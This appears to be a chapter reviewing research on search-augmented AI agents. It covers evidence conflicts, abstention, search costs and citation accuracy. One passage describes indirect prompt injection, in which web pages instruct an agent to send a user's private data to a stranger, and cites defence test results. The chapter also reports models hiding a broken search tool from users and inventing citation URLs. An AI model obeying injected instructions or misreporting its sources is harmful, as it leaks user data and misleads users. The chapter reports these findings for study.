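A strict quotation rule can make a model's answers less truthful. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4% truthful. When Gopher answered without any evidence, it was truthful 31.0% of the time, partly because it gave uninformative answers more often.

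When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. It also stated that firemen burn houses that contain controversial books, citing a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The raters' comments suggest that they noticed such answers weren't literally true, but their instructions didn't cover metaphor or fiction. The true answer is also difficult to support with a quote, because few pages state that an energy drink doesn't cause wings to grow. GopherCite correctly answered that people use all of their brain, since there are articles debunking the myth that they use only 10%.

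Some true statements can't be supported by a short quotation. For example, to support the claim that no US president was an AI researcher, a model would have to go through the occupations of all the presidents. A single quotation can also mislead when it comes from a study that others have failed to replicate.

### GopherCite and Sparrow compared

Glaese and colleagues compared Sparrow with GopherCite on the ELI5 test set, using GopherCite's rating procedure. Sparrow had to run a search for every question and chose among four candidate answers, while GopherCite chose among 16. Raters found 59% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, compared with 54% of Sparrow's, but they preferred Sparrow's answer 63% of the time.

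The difference in support is well within the margin of error, which is about 7 points for each system. Ratings also vary between rounds. GopherCite scored 66.9% on this test set in its own paper, so its two scores differ by more than the two systems' scores do here. The preference for Sparrow is clearer, with a 90% interval of 56 to 70%, but it doesn't show that Sparrow used evidence better. In the GopherCite study, raters' preferences often depended on how an answer was structured.

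Sparrow did this with a quarter as many parameters as GopherCite and much shorter extracts. But it uses only one extract per reply, so it can't combine evidence from several pages or detect when they disagree. Glaese and colleagues think further rules could reduce how often it copies the extract word for word.

### When a page contradicts what the model knows

Most of these tests don't show whether a reply comes from the evidence or from what the model learned in training, because the two usually agree. To find out which one a model follows, researchers give it a page that contradicts its own answer.

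Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models on 450 factual questions, many of them about films and books. A program made up a false answer to each question and stated it as a fact. One such sentence named John Farrow, who died in 1963, as the director of the television series *Breaking Bad*. The models received these sentences in three situations:

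- The false sentence came directly before the question.
- The model first answered from memory. The user then wrote that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and asked again.
- The instructions told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. This test used 100 of the questions.

The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. For the second situation, it lists results separately for the one-third of questions whose subjects had the fewest Wikipedia page views and the one-third whose subjects had the most.

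| Model | Sentence before the question | After answering: obscure subjects | After answering: well-known subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 64% | 43% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 85% | 54% | 51% |

When the models had only the page, they nearly always repeated its false answer. Without the false sentence, they answered only 40 to 62% of the questions correctly, so some of the time they had no correct answer to give up. In another version of the test, a single-message prompt reminded each model of its earlier answer. Only Llama was significantly less likely to switch to the false answer when its earlier answer was correct. It switched on 56.6% of the questions it had answered correctly and 83.0% of those it had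 answered wrongly. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 98.2% and 98.3%.

Four of the five models were more likely to keep an answer about a well-known subject if they had already given it in the conversation. This matters because users often ask dialogue agents to check something they have just said from memory. In this test the tendency was useful, since the new source was always wrong. If a well-known fact had changed since training, the same tendency could make an agent reject a correct page.

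Earlier research suggests that this risk is real. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes an experiment on facts that never change, facts that change over time and facts that people dispute. Contradicting text changed the models' answers most easily for facts that never change. New information changed their answers less easily for facts that change regularly, which most need a search.

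How a page is written also affects whether the model follows it. According to Jeripity Venkata, this explains why two earlier studies seemed to disagree. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced a name in an existing passage with a wrong one, and models kept their own answer about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models accepted about 96% of them. Replacing one name leaves behind details that fit only the original, so the passage is less convincing.

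Repetition can also make a model more likely to follow what it reads. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 questions with a contradicting passage. It followed the passage 49.4% of the time, and 73.5% of the time with eight times as much supporting context. Giving more weight to a repeated claim is reasonable if the pages are independent of each other, but many web pages copy from one another, so a search can return the same mistake several times.

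These experiments measure what models do when there is a conflict, but not how often conflicts happen. Augenstein reports that conflicts are rare in text from real searches and that artificial tests exaggerate their influence. With real search results, models made more use of pages that resembled the query and pages written in a direct, assertive style, such as those on fact-checking sites. The models were less faithful to long texts.

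### When the sources disagree with each other

An agent that reads several pages may also find that they contradict each other. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 5,781 examples of such contradictions and tests seven models on them. In about half of the examples, one answer is correct and the model has to find it.

The models did best when the sources described different points in time. GPT-5 answered 68.0% of these questions correctly, although the researchers had added dates to many of the statements. When some of the evidence was deliberate misinformation, GPT-5 scored 61.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.6%. The questions were hardest when one source contained faulty reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on these, at 44.3%.

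In the other examples, every source is legitimate and a good reply covers all of them. The sources may express different political views or describe different people with the same name. Yang and colleagues estimated how much each source had contributed to a model's summary by measuring how much more probable the summary became when a separate model could read that source, averaged over all combinations of the other sources.

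The models gave too much weight to the first source. When the sources were about different people with the same name, the first one accounted for 69.0% of the contribution to Llama 3.1's summaries. With about three sources per question, an equal share would have been about a third. In a search agent, the order usually comes from the search engine, so its ranking could determine which view dominates the reply.

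A rater who checks only whether the evidence supports each claim in a reply would miss what the reply left out. On questions with opposing viewpoints, the evidence supported 92.5% of the claims made by gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, but the model's summaries still drew unevenly on the sources.

### Implausible evidence in medicine

The most worrying results come from medicine. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) started with 203 questions about whether a treatment works, each with reports of the clinical trials needed to answer it. They replaced the treatment throughout the question and the reports with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a toxic substance. This gave 809 altered questions, some with apparent trial evidence for the benefits of heroin or a bowling ball.

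The nine models often answered that the effect was uncertain when they didn't have the trial reports, but once given the reports, they treated the altered trials much like the real ones and gave confident answers. For toxic substances, up to 80% of the models' written reasoning showed no sign of recognising a problem. Sometimes a model explained the problem away, as when one took a SIM card in a trial report to be some kind of flat, possibly absorbable material.

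Mo and colleagues tried several kinds of warning:

- A prompt that encouraged scepticism made models answer "uncertain" somewhat more often. But even with this prompt, no model's rate of such answers was as much as 13 percentage points higher for altered treatments than for real ones.
- Telling the model that it was an experienced clinician made no difference.
- A second model flagged implausible or dangerous evidence, and the flags went into the prompt. The two small models in this test became slightly more uncertain but still tended to accept the evidence.
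- Having the same two models answer from memory before they saw the evidence also helped only a little.

The results partly reflect the task, because the questions ask what the given studies show, and a model can report that correctly without endorsing the treatment. A good reply would still point out that no real trial could have tested a bowling ball as a medicine. The nine models, which include GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are also weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

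Mo and colleagues also examined one model's internal representation of the word "toaster" as it read an altered report. At the first mention, the representation was that of an ordinary object, but after about six mentions it resembled that of a real treatment. Random text that contained the word the same number of times did not have this effect. The model evidently had the relevant knowledge, but the evidence overrode it.

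### Teaching a model which one to follow

Training a model to follow the pages it retrieves helps when its own knowledge is out of date and does harm when the page is wrong. Suppose an agent meets 100 conflicts between a page and its own knowledge, and the page is right in 80 of them and the agent's knowledge in the other 20. If it follows the page 95% of the time, regardless of which is right, it gives 77 correct answers. If it follows the page 60% of the time, it gives 56. On a subject full of misinformation, where the page is right in only 20 of the conflicts and the agent's knowledge in the other 80, the same rates give 23 and 44 correct answers. Changing how often the agent follows pages overall only exchanges one kind of error for the other, so to do well on both subjects it has to recognise which pages to believe.

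Several existing methods change only the model's general preference between its own knowledge and the pages it retrieves. Telling the model to use its own knowledge had a very large effect on GPT-5.5 and Claude, but a model that follows this instruction will also ignore a correct page. Sceptical prompts instruct the model to judge each case, and they achieved much less in the medical tests.

Lou and colleagues can shift the preference without a prompt or further training. They average a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, over questions alone and over the same questions with a contradicting passage. The difference between the two averages is a direction v. While the model is working on a new question, software changes its activations h in one layer to

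h′ = h + αv.

A positive α makes the model rely more on knowledge stored in its parameters, and a negative α makes it rely more on the page. In one test, Llama 3.1 answered from memory 33.7% of the time without this change and 56.8% with a positive α. With a negative α, the share of answers taken from the page rose from 49.4% to 55.5%. The developer still has to choose α, and the method doesn't identify which source is correct.

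Yang and colleagues apply a similar technique to disagreements between sources. They average the model's activations from reading each source alone, then push its activations towards that average when it reads the sources together. This raised accuracy on questions with one correct answer and made summaries more balanced. The method reduces the advantage a source gets from coming first, but it gives no extra weight to the more reliable source.

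Rating whether a page supports a reply can't fully teach a model to tell true claims from false ones, because the ratings reward agreement with the page. GopherCite's raters had to reject answers they knew to be false, but this only helps when the rater knows that the source is wrong.

Outcome rewards are more promising, because they depend on whether the answer is correct and not on where it came from. But they can teach a model to resist bad pages only if its training includes such pages. Search-R1 searched a copy of Wikipedia during training, which may be why harmful documents misled it so often in *AdaSearch*'s test.

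Some methods directly target the choice between parametric knowledge and the context, as the rewards in *Trust Within?* do. Jeripity Venkata mentions another, Knowledgeable-R1 by Wu and colleagues (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to balance the two, but the experiments with the five models did not test it. Augenstein's research group compared a wide range of techniques for improving the use of context, from prompts to changes in a model's internal computation, and found that none was clearly the best. Larger models did better on average, but a smaller model could outperform them with the technique that suited it best.

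Mo and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt is not enough and that the solution probably has to come from training. The training data would need some questions where the page is wrong and others where the model's knowledge is out of date. Developers can produce the first kind by altering pages, though models may learn to spot the alterations instead of judging the claims. The second kind has to come from real changes that happen after the model's training data ends, so developers would have to collect new examples for each new model.

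## What searching gains and what it costs

A reply can closely follow the page it cites and still be false, so ratings of how well the page supports the reply don't show how much searching improves accuracy. Measuring that requires checking the facts in replies written with and without a search. Searching also has drawbacks, such as making agents more likely to try to answer questions that have no answer.

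### How often Sparrow was right

Glaese and colleagues ran a small study of factual accuracy. Raters asked factual questions and follow-ups, and were not told to provoke mistakes. They held 100 conversations with the full version of Sparrow and 100 with a prompted Chinchilla that never searched. Some of the paper's authors then rated the replies on a five-point scale from false to true, ignoring the evidence shown with them and checking their claims against outside sources. They left out replies they were unsure about and replies with nothing to check, such as small talk.

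After each conversation, the rater also said how trustworthy the AI was, on a seven-point scale.

| | Prompted model without search | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| Replies true or mostly true | 63% | 82% |
| Replies entirely true | 44% | 63% |
| Conversations rated trustworthy or very trustworthy | 54% | 69% |
| Conversations rated very trustworthy | 23% | 34% |

The share of replies that were false or mostly false fell from 37% to 18%. But the two systems differed in more than search. Sparrow had also been trained with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and it chose the best of eight candidate replies. The judges were also rating their own system, and they would have recognized its replies from the evidence in the transcripts.

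Glaese and colleagues isolated the effect of evidence better by having the same reinforcement-trained model answer general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA with and without evidence. They grouped the questions by the gender, country and occupation of the people they were about, and evidence improved accuracy in every group.

The 82% applies only to the kinds of questions these raters chose to ask. Glaese and colleagues note that anyone who sets out to find errors in Sparrow's answers will find them easily. The ratings also don't measure helpfulness, so a true reply to the wrong question counts as a success.

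### Whether trust rose with correctness

Trust and correctness rose by similar amounts on average, 15 and 19 percentage points respectively. The trust figures are less certain because they come from only about 100 ratings per model. The increase in trust is about 2.2 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is unclear.

These averages don't show whether raters trusted the right conversations. Suppose each conversation had four factual replies and the errors were spread at random. Then 16% of conversations with the prompted model would be free of errors (0.63⁴), and 45% of Sparrow's (0.82⁴). Raters trusted 54% and 69%, so they would have trusted a conversation containing an error in at least 38 of every 100 with the prompted model and 24 of every 100 with Sparrow. Real errors probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both minimums.

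Reading the evidence helps users catch mistakes, but only seeing that a source is there may make them trust a false reply more. A better test would therefore compare users' trust in conversations with and without errors.

### Pages that support harmful replies

When raters tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. Sparrow resisted these attempts better than the prompted model on most rules, but not on the rules against stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, insults and microaggressions (small slights against a group of people).

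Glaese and colleagues suspect that searching is part of the reason Sparrow gave replies that broke its rules. Sparrow often found convincing pages to support its replies on medical and financial topics, and it could also find pages that supported stereotypes, since its search did not block forums. A page about drug doses makes a reply about them look plausible and supported, which raises the reply's preference score even though a rule forbids it. Sparrow's reranking formula did little to counter this, because breaking one of the 23 rules barely lowered the combined score.

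The researchers also give two explanations unrelated to search. They had collected less training data for these rules, to protect raters from upsetting material. Many raters who compared replies had also never worked on the rules, so they may have picked rule-breaking replies without knowing it. The researchers don't separate the effects of the three causes.

Web pages can also contain instructions aimed at the agent, an attack called indirect prompt injection. A page might tell an agent to send the user's private data to a stranger. An agent that answers from memory never reads such a page. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on safety tests published with the model, gives a 99.79% success rate in resisting these attacks, up from 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Gray Swan ran a harder test with 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, operate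 computers or use tools. Given 15 attempts per scenario, attackers had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The possible damage depends on what else the agent can do. An agent that can only search and reply might mislead the user, while one with access to email could leak the user's messages.

### Questions that have no answer

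Researchers at Apple and Duke University measured another cost in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. They wanted to know whether a search tool makes models worse at abstaining, which here includes saying that the answer is unknown, expressing serious doubt or asking for clarification. Their test has 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, of three kinds:

- Some ask about something nobody knows yet, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup.
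- Some rest on a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay.
- Some leave out necessary information. "What is the capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the US state.

The researchers matched the unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar length and meaning, such as how many cubs a tiger gives birth to. This makes it harder for a model to identify the unanswerable ones by their style. The researchers ran nine models on every question, with and without a tool that could search a 2025 copy of Wikipedia up to ten times per question.

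The table shows the average percentage of answerable questions the models answered correctly, and of unanswerable ones on which they abstained.

| Kind of question | Correct answers, no search | Correct answers, search | Abstentions, no search | Abstentions, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 40.7 | 60.2 | 65.0 | 60.4 |
| False premise | 50.8 | 65.3 | 69.6 | 60.7 |
| Missing information | 73.8 | 80.6 | 27.7 | 22.0 |
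| Overall | 55.5 | 68.8 | 54.7 | 47.7 |

Search raised the share of correct answers by 13.3 percentage points and lowered the share of correct abstentions by 7.0. The paper reports these changes as 24.0% and 12.8%, which are relative to the scores without search.

Most of the fall in abstention comes from Hermes 3, a small model with 3 billion weights. Averaged over the three kinds of question, it abstained 65.4% of the time without search and 27.5% with it. (The paper gives 60.8% for the first figure, which doesn't match its own results for the three kinds.) Among the other eight models, correct abstentions fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, while correct answers rose from 58.0% to 70.7%. With search, these eight abstained about as often as before on questions whose answer is unknown, and about 4 points less often on each of the other two kinds.

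Whether search helps overall also depends on how many questions are unanswerable. Based on the averages for all nine models, search lowers the total number of correct responses only if more than about two-thirds of the questions have no answer. The share in ordinary conversations is probably far smaller. For a developer who considers a false answer much worse than a missing one, the break-even share would be lower.

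The language model GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, and its labels matched a human annotator's on 84 of 100 responses to unanswerable questions. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, it labeled a response an abstention and the human did not, so the true abstention rates may be somewhat lower. These errors matter less for the comparison if they are equally common with and without search.

### The cost of a correct response

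To compare the benefits of searching with its costs, the researchers defined a measure called tokens per correctness. It converts every cost into an equivalent number of written tokens. For a single question, the cost is

g + 0.25x + 500s,

where g is the number of tokens the model writes, x is the number it reads, including retrieved pages, and s is the number of searches. Tokens per correctness is the total cost of all the questions divided by the number of correct responses. A correct response is either a right answer or an appropriate abstention, and a lower value is better.

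Here is an invented example with ten questions:

| | Without search | One search per question |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written per question | 100 | 150 |
| Tokens read per question | 40 | 1,000 |
| Cost per question | 110 | 900 |
| Correct responses | 5 | 6 |
| Tokens per correctness | 220 | 1,500 |

Total token use rises from 1,100 to 9,000, so the one additional correct response takes 7,900 tokens. Tokens per correctness does not show this figure because it averages the tokens used for searching over all six correct responses.

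In the study, the average number of tokens per correct response rose from 382 without search to 765 with it. Based on these averages and the accuracy figures, each additional correct response took roughly 7,000 tokens, about 18 times the average without search. That number would be lower if fewer of the questions were unanswerable.

The weight of 500 tokens per search is too low for the prices the paper cites. Its model costs $0.60 per million output tokens and its search service costs $5 per 1,000 searches, so one search costs as much as about 8,300 output tokens. With a weight of 8,300, the searching system in the example would need about 14,600 tokens per correctness. A weight of 500 would suit a model that costs $10 per million tokens, because searches make up a smaller share of the bill when the model is more expensive.

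Most of the models used more resources when they answered an unanswerable question than in any other outcome. A search for the winner of the 2030 World Cup can't succeed before the tournament is played, but a model may respond to the failure by searching again.

### When more searching stops helping

The researchers also varied how many times o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, could search for each question.

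| Searches allowed | Correct responses | Tokens per correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.9% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.9% | 4,661 |
| 7 | 60.7% | 6,510 |
| 19 | 60.1% | 9,120 |

The first search accounted for most of the overall gain, and allowing more than three brought no further overall improvement. Answers to answerable questions kept improving slightly up to about seven searches, but correct abstentions fell from 52.3% with no searches to 46.3% with 19. Only the trend is useful here, because token use per correct response was much higher than in the main test, where o4-mini needed about 1,020 tokens with up to ten searches.

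In another test, researchers looked for unnecessary searches among questions that six models had answered correctly. They cut each record of searches short, one search at a time, and had the model answer from what was left. On average, the models had run 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough. That is 70.5% too many, but only about one unnecessary search for every four questions.

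Longer reasoning also brought little benefit. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled its tokens per correctness, from 517 to 1,492. Correct answers rose by only 0.5 points and correct abstentions fell by 1.2, changes small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI's deep research version of o4-mini, which runs long series of searches, gave the most correct answers of the three OpenAI systems in this comparison, but it used about 38,900 tokens per correctness, 221 times as many as GPT-4o-mini without search.

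### Bad pages and earlier turns

The quality of the pages affected the cost of searching more than it affected the accuracy of the answers. The table gives averages for six of the models.

| Source of pages | Correct answers | Correct abstentions | Tokens per correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 2025 | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Wikipedia, 2018 | 71.1% | 47.9% | 900 |
| General web text without Wikipedia | 70.1% | 50.1% | 2,607 |
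| Live web search | 72.3% | 46.5% | 902 |

When the models searched general web text, they needed 3.6 times as many tokens per correct answer as with the newest Wikipedia, because they kept searching after poor results. Using a Wikipedia seven years out of date lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, so few of these questions can have depended on recent facts. The test therefore provides little evidence about how much searching helps with recent facts, which is one of its main benefits.

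How often the models abstained depended heavily on what the pages contained. The researchers used a language model to sort the pages retrieved for unanswerable questions. Some pages appeared to support an answer, while others indicated that there wasn't one, for example by describing a problem as unsolved. The six models abstained on only 16 to 20% of the questions when all the sorted pages supported an answer, but on 89 to 99% when all of them indicated that there wasn't one.

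Part of this difference may come from the questions themselves, because a famous unsolved problem is easy to recognise and has pages describing it as unsolved. Such helpful pages were rare, making up 13 to 22% of the results for unanswerable questions. People seldom write pages explaining, for example, that tigers don't lay eggs. For the question about Georgia, a page that correctly names Atlanta as the state capital supports one reading without mentioning the other.

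Earlier turns in a conversation also affect whether a model abstains. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini the same final question after different earlier turns, in conversations of up to nine turns. After a series of answerable questions, the model became less likely to abstain on an unanswerable one. After a series of unanswerable questions, its abstention rate held steady or improved slightly. Most conversations with a dialogue agent resemble the first case, so testing with single questions may overstate how well the agent abstains. Costs rose with the length of every type of conversation, partly because the model processes the earlier turns again.

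### Getting models to abstain more

The Apple and Duke researchers tried four remedies that need no training. Three of them change the model's instructions or procedure. The fourth adds ten artificial documents for each question to the search collection, all indicating that the question has no answer. These are the averages for the same six models, using Wikipedia:

| Method | Correct answers | Correct abstentions | Tokens per correctness |
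|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Tell the model it may abstain | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Show examples of abstaining | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Have the model first judge whether the question is answerable | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
| Add artificial documents | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

Showing the searching models examples of abstaining raised correct abstentions by 13.2 points, lowered correct answers by 1.8 points and reduced the cost by a fifth. That is a good trade for most uses, but the models still failed to abstain on more than a third of the unanswerable questions, and the researchers conclude that such measures don't fix the underlying problem. With the examples, the searching models did better on both answerable and unanswerable questions than the same six models without search or examples, which scored 59.8% for correct answers and 52.5% for correct abstentions. A fair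 test of search itself would also show the examples to the models without search.

The best method varied between models. For Kimi-K2, the examples raised correct abstentions by 17 points and lowered correct answers by only 0.3. For GPT-4o-mini, they raised correct abstentions by 19.5 points but lowered correct answers by 4.2. Developers would have to test the instructions on the model they plan to use.

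The artificial documents probably had little effect because they ranked low in the results or were outnumbered by ordinary pages. Developers also can't add documents to the collection when an agent searches the open web, so the agent has to rely on instructions or training. Outcome rewards like those used in Search-R1 don't teach an agent to abstain if every training question has an answer.

Training can also make a model abstain less often, even without search. Glaese and colleagues tested Sparrow with questions about people whose short descriptions didn't contain enough information to answer, so the right response was "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, the model gave that response less often and tended to answer with a stereotype instead.

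### Newer models with and without search

The models in the Apple and Duke study date from 2025 or earlier, and today's leading models can answer far more questions correctly without searching. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 shows how often the model made factual errors with web browsing off and on. The figures below are for GPT-5's reasoning version on three public sets of prompts that call for long factual answers.

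| Subject of the answer | Browsing off | Browsing on |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Specific objects, such as people or places | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% |

In OpenAI's test, the model made few errors about concepts and objects even without browsing, so search could correct little there. Biographies involve dates and other details that a model is less likely to have memorised, and their error rate was almost three-quarters lower with browsing. The test compares the same model with and without browsing, so it measures the effect of search much more directly than the Sparrow study does.

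Real users' questions produced more errors. On ChatGPT traffic with browsing enabled, OpenAI found that 4.5% of the claims by the same version of GPT-5 were wrong and 4.8% of its replies contained a major error. Its replies averaged 7.2 correct claims, which implies roughly one wrong claim in every three replies. The version of GPT-5 that answers without extended reasoning also had browsing, but 9.6% of its claims were wrong. The figure was 12.7% for o3, which OpenAI lists as the reasoning version's predecessor. Search therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy, and differences between models can matter as much as the search tool.

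Google's FACTS tests use separate sets of questions to measure how well a model searches and how well it recalls facts. According to The Decoder, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8% on questions that call for a search and 76.4% on questions it had to answer from memory, while GPT-5 scored 77.7% and 55.8%. The gap between a model's two scores does not measure the benefit of searching, because the search questions concern specific details or topics missing from the training data. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the search questions and 35% fewer on the memory questions. These figures imply that the older model was wrong about 36% of the time on both sets.

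Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 when answering factual questions without outside sources, and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but within the margin of error. The drop in abstention matters for an agent that uses the model's uncertainty to decide when to search, because a model that guesses more readily may also fail to search when it should.

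OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's factual accuracy on conversations in which users had reported errors by earlier models. It made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings that allow little reasoning. OpenAI does not separate replies based on a search from replies written from memory, so this result doesn't show how much search contributed.

The same system card includes a test in which the search tool doesn't work on a task that would normally need it. The model fails if its final message doesn't mention the problem. With the most reasoning allowed, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Such failures are serious because the user may believe that a reply from memory is based on current sources. In the Apple and Duke study, by contrast, the tool always worked and the models had to recognise that no page could help.

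### Whether citations lead to the right page

A citation is useful only if the page exists and supports the claim. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* described a Tow Center for Digital Journalism test of eight search tools, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Gemini and Copilot. The researchers took excerpts from ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and asked every tool to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They chose excerpts for which Google returned the original article in its first three results, so the task was easy for an ordinary search engine.

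The tools rarely declined to answer when they couldn't identify an article, and instead gave wrong or speculative answers. Paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than free ones. Some tools invented web addresses, which users can't use to check a claim. Others linked to copies of an article on other sites, which credits the wrong publisher but may still let users check the claim.

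Some publishers in the test block the programs that AI companies use to collect pages, so a tool may have had no permitted way to read the article. In that case, it should have reported that it couldn't access the article. Licensing deals between publishers and AI companies didn't guarantee accurate citations.

The test measures whether a tool can find the source of a quotation, which differs somewhat from citing pages for its own claims, as a dialogue agent does. It also predates the current models by more than a year. But the failure to decline matches what the Apple and Duke researchers found with unanswerable questions. In both tests, a search tool gave models more material for an answer, but they often answered even when it wasn't enough.

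Researchers auditing current products often want to send thousands of questions through a developer interface instead of typing them into ChatGPT. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds*, reports on a test of whether OpenAI's developer interface or Google's results can stand in for the citations ChatGPT shows. Both matched the websites ChatGPT cited more often than the exact pages. Whether a citation supports a claim depends on the exact page, so an audit through the developer interface could misrepresent what ChatGPT's users see.

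### Which questions favour a search

Searching helps most with specific details that a model is unlikely to have memorised. GPT-5's results on biographies are the clearest example. The largest gain in the Apple and Duke study, 19.5 points, was on the answerable questions matched with questions about the unknown. Many of these answerable questions concern particular events. Searching helps even more with facts that changed after a model's training, but these tests contain too few such questions to measure how much.

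A strong model can usually answer questions about well-known, stable facts without searching, unless the user wants a source or an error would have serious consequences. If the agent searches on a medical question, it has to give general information from a reliable page without giving the personal medical advice that Sparrow's rules forbade.

Models should abstain from answering questions about the future, and most of the models did so about equally often with and without search. Searching mostly wastes money here, unless the event may have happened since the model's training ended. For example, a model trained before the 2030 World Cup can't determine from memory whether the tournament has taken place. It needs the current date and, after the final, a search.

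If a question leaves out necessary information, the agent should usually ask for it or cover both readings before it searches. Even without search, the models in the study abstained on only 27.7% of such questions. Some of these failures to abstain may have done little harm. If an American chatbot guesses the wrong Georgia, for example, most users will make clear which one they meant.

Questions with false premises are harder to classify. Search made models abstain less often on them, but a page can also provide the correction if the query leaves out the user's assumption, as the query about Big Ben did in Sparrow's prompt. If the query keeps the assumption, as in "how many eggs do tigers lay", the search could return a page about the eggs of tiger salamanders, and the model could copy a number from it.
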